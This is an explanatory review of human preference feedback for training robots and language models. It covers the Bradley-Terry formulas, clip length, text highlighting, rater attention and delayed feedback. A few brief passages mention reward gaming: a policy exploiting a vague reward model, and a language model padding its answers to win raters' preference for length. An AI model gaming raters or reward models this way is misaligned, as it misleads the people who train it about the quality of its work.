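# Human preference feedback on robot motion and on text: how raters judge each and what carries over to language agents

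## How choices between two behaviours train a robot or a language model

Preference feedback is a person's judgment of which of two behaviours is better, which developers collect to train a machine. They use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula that measures it, as with a robot's backflip or a readable summary. The person judging, called the rater, compares two short video clips of a robot, usually a simulated one, or two or more passages written by a language model. In both cases the rater does little more than pick one, and training takes hundreds or thousands of these choices.

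The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula, or a game supplies it as points. Without either, a person could reward each action. But these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that paying someone to watch it all would cost far too much. They instead had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, then trained a second system on those judgments to score the rest.

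### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. The policy, a neural network that picks the robot's next action from sensor readings, acts in a simulated world and produces trajectories, which are step-by-step records of situations and actions. Software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from these trajectories and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". Meanwhile, a second network, the reward model, is continually updated to fit all the choices so far. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

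The best-known product of this loop is a one-legged simulated robot that does backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), training it took about 900 choices and less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers did the rating themselves. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but the resulting robot flipped less gracefully. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person has to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

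Because the rater answers so few questions, the choice of pairs matters. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, each on a different random resample of the rater's choices, and asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. In the robot tasks, the researchers collected a quarter of them from the untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate as the policy improved. This is online feedback, in which raters judge the policy's current behaviour. A reward model trained only on choices between clumsy clips has little basis for scoring a policy that is no longer clumsy, and the results were poor when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start.

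### From choices to scores

The reward model gives a number to every step of a clip, yet no rater ever supplies such a number. It has to work backwards from choices between whole clips, and the bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards within each clip and set the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

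$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for that step. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two sums, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

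Suppose the rewards in clip 1 sum to 1.1 and those in clip 2 sum to 0.6. Then exp(1.1) is about 3.00 and exp(0.6) is about 1.82, and 3.00 / (3.00 + 1.82) is about 0.62. If the rewards are right, raters will choose clip 1 about 62 times in 100.

Fitting means changing $\hat r$ until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

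$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, m \log p + (1-m)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 of a pair, and $m$ records the answer: 1 for clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and 0.5 for a tie. A "can't tell" never enters the sum. In the example, a rater who picks clip 1 adds 0.47 to the loss and a rater who picks clip 2 adds 0.97, so the second answer pushes harder on the scores. A tie pulls the two sums together. No single choice reveals which moment of a clip won it, but across several hundred choices the steps that keep turning up in preferred clips end up with higher scores. All this assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, its partial return, which is open to dispute.

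Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, though nobody had measured how often those raters slipped. The adjustment turns 0.62 into 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.61. The change is trivial for a close pair like this but matters when one clip is plainly better. With a gap of 10 between the sums, the original formula puts the chance that a rater picks the worse clip at about 1 in 22,000, but real people press the wrong key or look away at a more or less constant rate, even when the answer is obvious. One such slip would add 10 to the loss, about twenty times as much as an ordinary answer, which would distort good scores during fitting. With the allowance, the chance of a wrong pick never falls below 5%, and the slip adds about 3 to the loss.

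On the eight robot tasks in the 2017 experiments, a policy trained with 700 human choices performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward formula.

### What changes for text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the same loop to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The rater sees a prompt $x$, such as an article, and several responses $y$, such as summaries of it. The reward model reads the prompt with one response and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, for the whole response, so there are no steps to add up. Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses at a time because reading the prompt takes most of the rater's time, and a rater who has read it can easily compare more than two. The probability of choosing one of the four is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four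 scores. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and scores of 1.1 and 0.6 again give 0.62.

A language model writes its response one word-piece at a time, so a response could also count as a trajectory, but the usual training doesn't treat it as one. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the common set-up as a bandit, the textbook name for a problem with one decision and one reward, which here comes at the end of the response. Training turns a rater's verdict on a robot clip into separate rewards for its steps, whereas it applies a verdict on a summary to the whole summary, without separating the good sentences from the bad.

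Raters of text compare responses to the same prompt, but robot clips generally begin in different situations. One robot may already be upright when its clip starts while the other lies on its back, and the rater has to judge what each does from there.

Then there is the starting point. The robot's policy begins by moving at random and has nothing to lose. A language model already writes fluent prose, which training on an imperfect reward model can wreck. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy $\pi$ on the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\rho$:

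$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, \big[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x) \big]$$

If the trained model has become twice as likely as the original to write a given response, the penalty subtracts 0.69β from that response's score. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the original to raise its score. The penalty keeps responses within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the tasks where raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

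The 2019 results were mixed on whether online feedback is as necessary for text as it was for robots. On one summarisation task, raters preferred the policy trained with online feedback 71% of the time over one trained on choices collected beforehand. On the style tasks, online feedback made no difference, perhaps because 5,000 comparisons were already enough, whereas the summarisation models used 60,000. Current practice is in line with the summarisation result. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that developers assume the best pairs come from a recent version of the model being trained, though he adds that the need for this is not well documented.

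### From simulated robots to language agents

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) traces the training of language models on human choices to an older field, preference-based reinforcement learning. Early experiments in that field asked people to compare whole trajectories on small problems, such as controlling a machine that could move in four independent ways. In 2017, researchers scaled this up to simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and to seven Atari games. Researchers applied the method to text in 2019, training summarisers that mostly learned to copy sentences, and it then spread through the industry. Companies now mix human choices with judgments by AI systems, in proportions they do not publish. Robotics researchers still do much what they did in 2017. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people watched side-by-side videos of a simulated arm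 pressing a button or opening a door, and each judged 50 pairs per task. The biggest change is in what language models produce. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from single responses to trajectories of user messages, reasoning, tool use and results. The trajectories in its own collection run from 2 to 64 turns.

A language agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a booking service. A run is the full record of one attempt at a task. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a ride-hailing service in which agents talk in Chinese with a simulated customer and have 26 tools. Eighteen look up information, such as saved addresses, routes and flight times, and the other eight create, confirm or cancel rides. In one run, the agent eventually got the customer the right trip, but first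 it asked again about something already settled, then cancelled and rebooked an itinerary that had already started.

This run is structured as a trajectory, like the hopping robot's. At each step the agent observes something (a customer's message, a search result), acts, and changes the situation it faces next. Once it has cancelled the itinerary, for example, it has to book another. A summary has no such chain of consequences. But the rater reads the run as a transcript instead of watching a video, and can skim or search it like any other document. Han and colleagues gave raters the transcripts of two successful runs for the same request and asked which was more efficient. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, with a penalty for each surplus tool call and each surplus message in place of the reward used in the robot studies. They used the result to set the weights in a benchmark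 score and did not train an agent on it.

An agent's transcript can get very long. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, imagine a researcher who leaves an agent working overnight and returns to 120 papers read, 12 hypotheses, 46 experiments and 166 reports. During the run, the agent cut six families of models down to two and adopted a scoring rule that threw out partly correct answers. Those two decisions affect every finding, but they take up only a few lines among hours of output.

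### How direct the evidence is

No published study appears to have asked the same raters to judge both robot clips and language-model responses and compared how they judge each. Comparisons of motion with text therefore rest mostly on separate studies by different teams, with different raters, tasks and instructions. Any of these differences may explain a gap between the motion and text figures as easily as the medium does.

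In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) showed 192 people two summaries of the same agent, a simulated character that has to unlock a door in a grid of squares. One was a video of highlights and the other was a text written by a language model. When asked which better conveyed the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text. Separate groups then had to pick out the right agent from one kind of summary, and neither group did significantly better. The text also interpreted the behaviour for the reader, as several participants remarked, so the preference for it is weak evidence of how people judge raw behaviour in either form.

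For each of several kinds of output, Ji and colleagues had ten people compare 100 pairs. Agreement among them was 73.2% for text and 60.8% for video. But the videos were scenes a model had generated from written prompts, and they differed from the texts in everything else too.

The cleanest control comes from speech. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took two responses to each of 100 prompts and randomly assigned 94 raters to read them or hear them read aloud. With about nine ratings per response, readers and listeners favoured the same response on 53 prompts, barely more than expected by chance. Near-ties explain part of the disagreement, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. The winner also changed on 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained ones.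 Like video, speech plays at its own pace, and a listener cannot skim it. But it is still language, and a robot's movement might shift people's choices more or less than a voice does.

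## Choosing how much behaviour to show the rater

Before collecting preferences, developers have to decide how much behaviour to show in each comparison. For a robot, they can show a single frame, a short clip or the whole attempt. The rater gives one answer per pair however long the pair takes to watch, so showing more behaviour in each pair yields fewer answers per hour.

### Frames and short clips

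Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks, and the policies did much worse with the same number of comparisons. Confused raters cannot explain that result, because a program supplied the answers in this test and always chose the option with the higher true reward. A comparison of frames depends on the reward at one moment, whereas a comparison of 1.5-second clips depends on the sum of 15 to 60 such rewards, so each answer about clips gives more information about the task.

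When people compared the clips, longer clips were much more helpful per clip and much less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening an already very short clip saved them little time. Above a certain length, answering time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun. They published no timings for different lengths, so this table uses made-up ones to show how the rule works.

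| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 3.0 s | 1,200 |
| 0.5 s | 3.1 s | 1,161 |
| 1.0 s | 3.3 s | 1,091 |
| 1.5 s | 4.0 s | 900 |
| 2.0 s | 5.0 s | 720 |
| 3.0 s | 7.0 s | 514 |

With clips of up to 1 second, the rater spends nearly all the time getting oriented, and extra footage adds almost no time to the answer. From 1.5 seconds on, every further half-second of clip adds a full second to the answer, so the rule gives a length of 1.5 seconds. At that length, the rater gives a quarter fewer answers per hour than with single frames, but sees movement. Doubling the clip to 3 seconds would reduce the number of answers by another 43%, and the added footage would mostly resemble what the rater has already seen. The human experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024) still used 1.5-second clips.

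The rule is based only on the rater's time, so a clip can satisfy it and still be too short to judge. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people rate clips of a one-legged hopping robot one at a time. They allowed up to 200 simulation steps per clip because 50 steps did not show enough to judge the hopping. They did not use longer clips because reward models tend to have more trouble learning from much longer ones.

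Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, arrive at a similar trade-off without considering the time raters need to get oriented. They assume that a rater judges a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess at how well the robot will do afterwards. Such a rater prefers a robot heading towards its goal to one heading away, even if both are the same distance from it on average. If the guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the resulting estimate of the policy's quality is off by at most

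$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a clip, and $N$ is the total number of steps the rater watches between updates of the policy. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Longer clips raise the square-root term because the same $N$ steps make up fewer clips. They lower the term with $\nu$ because the rater's guess is about a more distant future and so counts for less.

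With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\nu = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the error is at most 2.19 with single steps, 1.12 with clips of 23 steps, which is about the best length, and 1.25 with clips of 40. If the rater watches four times as much, the best length rises to about 31. Assmus and colleagues saw the same pattern with a simulated running robot, where the best clip length rose with the viewing budget across the six budgets they tried. A program gave the answers there too, so the experiment did not test how well people guess what happens after a clip ends.

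### What short clips leave out

Christiano and colleagues' instructions to raters had to make up for missing context. Before rating clips of an Atari game, raters played it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They were to judge only what they saw and ignore how the player had got into its situation. If the player was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

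This was not always enough. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, a policy trained on 5,500 human choices never got past the first level, whereas one trained on choices generated from the game's score eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the score itself. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips confused the raters.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also used clips of about 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. They compared the reward model's scores with the real game score over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, about a minute of play. Over 25 steps of Q\*bert, the model trained on human choices missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps it matched the game score well, probably because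 small errors cancel out over a longer stretch. The pattern was similar in the game Hero. A model trained on program-generated choices did pick up the fine distinctions in Q\*bert, so the clips contained the information, and the human raters either missed it or didn't think it mattered.

The policy in the 2018 study also learned Q\*bert about as well from human choices as from generated ones. The clips were as short as before, but this time the policy had recordings of an expert player to start from, so short clips need not ruin training. Errors also don't always cancel out over a longer stretch. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the reward model did not match the game score. Short clips may have encouraged this, since 1.7 seconds is long enough to see a hit but often too short to see the result. Ibarz and colleagues trained only one policy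 per game and feedback schedule on human choices, so chance could account for some of these differences. They also warn that a policy can exploit a reward model that is vague about when points are earned.

Tasks with several stages cause another problem, because two random clips may show different stages. To open a window, a robot arm has to grip the handle and then pull it, so one clip may show the arm reaching and the other may show it pulling. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed raters pairs of 20-step clips from this task and asked which did more to achieve the goal. Raters tended to choose the clip that began later in the attempt. Since all the clips came from an expert policy, these choices mostly reflected how far the arm had got and gave little information about how to grip a handle well.

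Luan and colleagues calculate that when raters strongly favour some stages of a task, the number of comparisons needed can grow with the square of the number of stages. If both clips in each pair come from the same stage, it grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Their method therefore estimates how long the policy takes to get from one situation to another and favours pairs of clips that are close by this measure. In their tests, the method had higher success rates than existing methods on multi-stage tasks.

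### Whole attempts

Showing raters the whole attempt keeps them from comparing different stages of a task, but it is slow. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments on whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. Each comparison therefore took less than a tenth as long on average.

A rater who watches a whole attempt sees how it turned out. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes whole trajectories as easy for experts to evaluate for this reason, but the main drawback it identifies is that the verdict is hard to trace back to particular moments. Showing whole attempts also avoids a dispute about what raters are judging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated choices between full trajectories because the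 sum of the rewards in a short clip predicts real people's choices poorly. Regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available ones, predicts those choices better. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the two measures give the same answer if both attempts start in the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part in the outcome of an action.

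In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), labels for complete trajectories also trained better robots. The quality labels came from a computed score, with no raters involved. On a task called Square, robots trained on whole-trajectory labels succeeded 84.3% of the time, against 48.0% for those trained on labels for the few steps around each moment. On a harder task, the rates were 13.3% and 3.7%. The score for a few steps depended heavily on the stage of the task, much as the raters' choices did in the window-opening experiment. The short labels did worse even though the researchers graded each set of steps only against others from a similar point in the attempt.

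Raters can also give more feedback after a long viewing by answering several questions about it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters compared pairs of robot trajectories on criteria they named themselves. On a toast-plating task, they made about 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Each judgment was about 50% faster than a single overall choice, because raters watched each pair of videos only once.

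### Whole responses and highlighted passages

Raters of text usually judge the whole response, even when it is very long. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of complete research reports. The closest equivalent to a clip is a sentence or a span (a passage of any length that the rater highlights).

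CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting most directly in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of long answers to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four raters read both answers, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. The highlights averaged about 80 words.

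All this took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Raters did most of their work reading the question and two long answers, which a plain choice also requires.

The model then rewrote its own answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite was paired with the version before it for training, and the rewrite counted as the better of the two. To compare the trained models, four people judged 263 pairs of their answers, and CH-Wang and colleagues turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on plain choices 1465. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means people would prefer the first model's answers about 73% of the time. That estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

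The experiment does not isolate the effect of highlighting. One model learned from improved text and the other from two ordinary answers, and no version rewrote its answers using general comments about the whole answer. Small units of comparison do not seem to explain much of the gain, because a model trained on only the original and the final rewrite scored 1612, which is not significantly worse than 1634. The benefit more likely came from telling the model what was wrong and letting it fix the text.

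Raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault, so an unmarked passage does not necessarily mean they disagreed. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators sometimes spotted the same unsupported claim but highlighted different amounts of text around it.

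AI systems can do the highlighting too. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o picked out up to two good and two poor phrases in each summary. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues found that language models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators but made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

Another approach leaves the rater out of the cutting altogether. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) fits a reward model to choices between whole responses but has it score each sentence $c_i$ in a response to prompt $x$ as

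$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

The sentence-level reward model scores each sentence by how much it changes the score of the text so far. The same sentence might therefore score well when it first appears and badly when it is repeated. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, this model beat one that scores only whole responses by 2.7%. The researchers chose sentences over word-pieces because a word-piece often has no clear meaning alone, and even people find it very hard to say which ones they prefer.

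### Why a sentence is not a clip

Assmus and colleagues split text into shorter pieces, as others have done with video. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model prompts likely to draw toxic language, split its continuations into sentences and compared random pairs of sentences, using a toxicity classifier in place of a rater. With the same amount of text compared in both cases, as the continuations grew from 64 to 256 word-pieces, training on sentences reduced toxicity faster and training on whole continuations reduced it more slowly. But toxicity suits this method unusually well, because an insult is usually recognisable without the sentences around it.

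Many other faults can't be judged from the passage alone. In the highlighting experiment, the reasons raters could tick included straying from the question, ignoring instructions, misrepresenting the source and leaving out other perspectives. A missing point doesn't appear in any sentence, and to check for any of these faults, a rater has to look outside the passage, at the prompt, the source or the rest of the answer.

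A robot clip loses less of the past, because much of it is reflected in the robot's current state. If a walking robot stumbled two seconds ago, the stumble affects what it can do now only through its present position, posture and speed. A clip shows all three, while a single frame leaves out the speed. It therefore makes sense to tell raters of motion to ignore whatever happened before the clip. The clip mostly leaves out what happens next, such as whether a lean will end in a step or a fall, and a rater can partly guess that from the movement.

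The same instruction would make many sentences impossible to judge. For example, "This makes it the cheaper option" may be true or false depending on what "it" refers to, which the sentence doesn't specify. A longer excerpt may not help, since the relevant words may be at the other end of the answer or in another document. Raters in the highlighting experiment therefore read both answers in full before marking passages. Unlike a clip, which saves time by limiting what the rater sees, highlighting saves no reading, but it makes the rater's feedback more specific. An excerpt from a language agent's run can leave out context from both before and after it, since an action may depend on an instruction from hours earlier and have effects that appear only hours later.

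## How raters attend to a moving clip and to a page of text

A robot clip plays at a fixed speed, so everyone who watches it is shown the same footage in the same order, even on replay: the approach, then the grasp, then the drop. With text, readers set their own pace and order. They can skim the opening, skip the ending, go back to the question or decide after two lines, so two people who chose between the same two answers may have read different parts of them.

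### What people look for in motion

Raters can judge the timing of a motion in its own right. In interviews for *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people compare robot trajectories, raters linked efficiency to speed, path length and time taken, and the quality of the work partly to smoothness.

People differ on which robot speed is best and how much speed matters. In *Analysis of User Preferences for Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence* (2021), Mimnaugh, Suomalainen and colleagues had 36 people watch three routes through a simulated museum from the robot's viewpoint, using a headset. Comfort, forward speed and the turns influenced their preferences most, and they favoured routes at one metre per second. Comfort probably mattered more to them than it would to someone watching the robot from outside. In *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements*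 (2024), participants split almost evenly between preferring faster and slower movement. For *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged whether a robot's handwriting movements looked human. They rated speed the least influential of four factors, at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for positioning.

These are mostly people's own accounts of their judgments, and people may be wrong about what swayed them. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) instead looked at what people did. In their data, 120 people supervised a real robot arm as it put blocks into holes, and could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. They trained a model to predict from seven features of the motion whether and when someone would step in. In most tests, removing a measure of path efficiency made the predictions worse, while removing the distance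 left to the goal made them better. They conclude that people pay less attention to how far the arm still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. Removing an input can improve a model for other reasons, such as less noise, so this result is only weak evidence of what people attend to.

### Giving some moments more weight

The standard formula for learning from choices adds up the rewards in a clip, so their order makes no difference. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each steady step and −2 for a stumble. One clip shows a stumble followed by three steady steps, and the other shows the three steady steps first. Both add up to 1, so the formula predicts that raters will split evenly, but many people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot recovers.

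Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two assumptions behind the sum: that the reward at each moment depends only on what is happening then, and that every moment counts equally. They replaced the sum with a weighted one:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t \, \hat r^2_t}$$

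The reward $\hat r_t$ now depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, and the weights in a clip add up to 1. A neural network learns both from the raters' choices. If it gave the four steps in the example weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the clip with the early stumble would total 0.7 and the one with the late stumble −0.8. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the clip with the early stumble would then be 82%.

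Kim and colleagues compared robots trained with this model, the standard model, and a model that keeps a memory of earlier steps but weights them all equally. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The last row shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | True reward | Standard sum | Memory, equal weights | Memory and learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
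| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain was largest in the maze, where the robot's direction matters. Memory with equal weights helped little there, which suggests that the weights made the difference. But the equal-weight version also used an older type of network, so the comparison doesn't show this conclusively. The two equal-weight models did better when the answers came from a program that added up the true rewards, which is further evidence that people were not simply adding up rewards.

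The learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. These were the weights that best predicted the raters' choices, but nobody tracked where the raters looked, so the weights may not reflect what caught their eye. The raters were also the researchers, who knew the tasks well.

Memory is useful for some behaviours. Kim and colleagues used 300 choices to teach a hopping robot to do double backflips, which a reward based on single moments failed to teach. The first rotation looks much like the second at any one moment.

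### When the reaction comes late

Raters who compare clips give their answer after watching them. When people give feedback while a robot is moving, the robot is already doing something else by the time they react. TAMER, a method from 2009, trains a system on a person's live feedback about how well it is doing. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the person needs time to assess the behaviour and respond, so it is unclear exactly which moment the feedback is about. TAMER therefore spreads the credit over earlier moments, according to how likely each delay is.

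Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. If a piece of behaviour lasted from time $t^s$ to $t^e$ and the feedback came at $t^f$, its share of the credit is

$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

where $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the probability density of the delay. A movement that began 1.5 seconds before the feedback and ended 1 second before it gets 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13. One that ended 5 seconds before gets nothing. With 15 minutes of such feedback, the system learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people. But the window is an assumption about how people react, and at 3.8 seconds it is more than twice as long as a typical robot clip. A choice between two short clips narrows down the time of a fault more than a live signal does.

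People who have to take over from a robot can react later still. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) suggest in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that supervisors get distracted, that small errors may be noticeable only once they have built up, and that a supervisor who has come to trust the robot may wait to see if it recovers. In the robot-arm study, too, many people waited until the arm had nearly finished. A late takeover teaches the robot the wrong lesson. For example, if the supervisor grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

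Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of takeovers by a simulated expert. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Its attempts ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

To correct for this, they ask experts afterwards how late they were, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. A stretch of driving that made even a slow-reacting expert take over then counts as worse than one that a quicker expert did not interrupt. These pairs go into the Bradley-Terry formula like any other preferences. With human experts on a simulated motorway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of attempts. The rate was 85% with a method that only imitates the expert's driving, 83%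 with one that also used 2,200 ordinary comparisons of clips, and 100% with one that assumes experts react promptly. The advantage was much smaller on a roundabout and at a junction.

The period before a takeover can also provide preferences. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from the robot-arm study to fit models that score the arm's behaviour at each moment. One model was based on the assumption that the behaviour got steadily worse before the person stepped in, and another on the assumption that it improved to a peak and then got worse. Forecasts of when the person would step in were off by an average of 0.94 seconds with the steady-decline model's scores and 1.11 seconds with the peak model's.

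Scrambling the order of the scores made the forecasts worse for five of the six models tested. Wang takes this as evidence that people respond to how the behaviour develops. But scrambling also hides which score is the latest, so even a forecast that used only the latest score would get worse.

### How people read two responses

Text doesn't move on while the rater thinks, so late reactions are not a problem, but it is harder to know what the rater has read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, for a dataset called PreferRead. It has 1,000 prompts, each with two responses from a language model, and three people chose the more helpful response in each pair. In all, 300 raters judged ten pairs each. The prompt and two responses averaged 356 words in total. All the text was blurred until raters moved the mouse over it, and software recorded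 which words they uncovered and for how long.

Raters skipped few words at the start of a response and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often spot the weaker response early and see no need to finish it. Stopping early may be a sensible way to save time, but the rater misses anything near the end that would have changed the verdict. Raters who disagreed had read about as much of the text as raters who agreed, so there is no sign that skipping made the choices less reliable. But agreement is a weak test of reliability, because raters who skip the same ending can agree while missing the same mistake.

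Training applies the rater's judgment to the whole response, so a false claim at the end of the preferred answer counts as part of a good answer even if the rater never read it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters questions about the later parts of both responses to encourage them to read to the end.

Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They returned most often to the response they ended up choosing (38.4% of trials). Of those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. The researchers describe returns to the prompt as rare, but they were about as common (26.1%) as returns to the rejected response (25.4%). In nearly three-quarters of trials, raters judged the responses from memory of the prompt, which could matter when the prompt contains an easily forgotten detail, such as a word limit.

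Raters who agreed with each other reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Rereading may lead to better judgments, or raters may just check easy pairs quickly and struggle longer with hard ones. The study can't separate these explanations. The method may also have changed how people read, since revealing text with a mouse is slower than moving one's eyes. Some people in a pilot study complained about this, and it may have discouraged them from finishing or rereading.

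### The same words, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when readers lose control of the pace. One group listened to responses and another read the same words. Listeners had to play each response to the end before they could replay it, while readers could go through the text however they liked. Trials averaged 136 seconds with audio and 79 with text. The two groups favoured the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts.

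Both listeners and readers rated longer responses higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim or see at a glance how long a response is. A reader can see that an answer fills half the screen and take that as a sign of thoroughness without checking what it adds. If they are right, the preference for length is partly a reading habit, and a language model can get higher ratings by padding its answers. But the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. In follow-up tests, the effect of length also varied with the voice, and it almost disappeared when people heard the earlier conversation as well as the responses.

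Listeners needed a smaller difference than readers did to prefer one response. Their ratings of the preferred response and the other one differed by 28 points out of 100 on average, compared with 42 for readers. A rule that treats small differences as ties would therefore discard more real preferences from listeners than from readers.

Readers and listeners both rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first. Since the effect wasn't limited to listeners, it probably comes from presenting the responses one after the other. Raters who watch robot clips in sequence may well have the same bias. Showing the clips side by side avoids it, but then the rater has to watch two robots at once.

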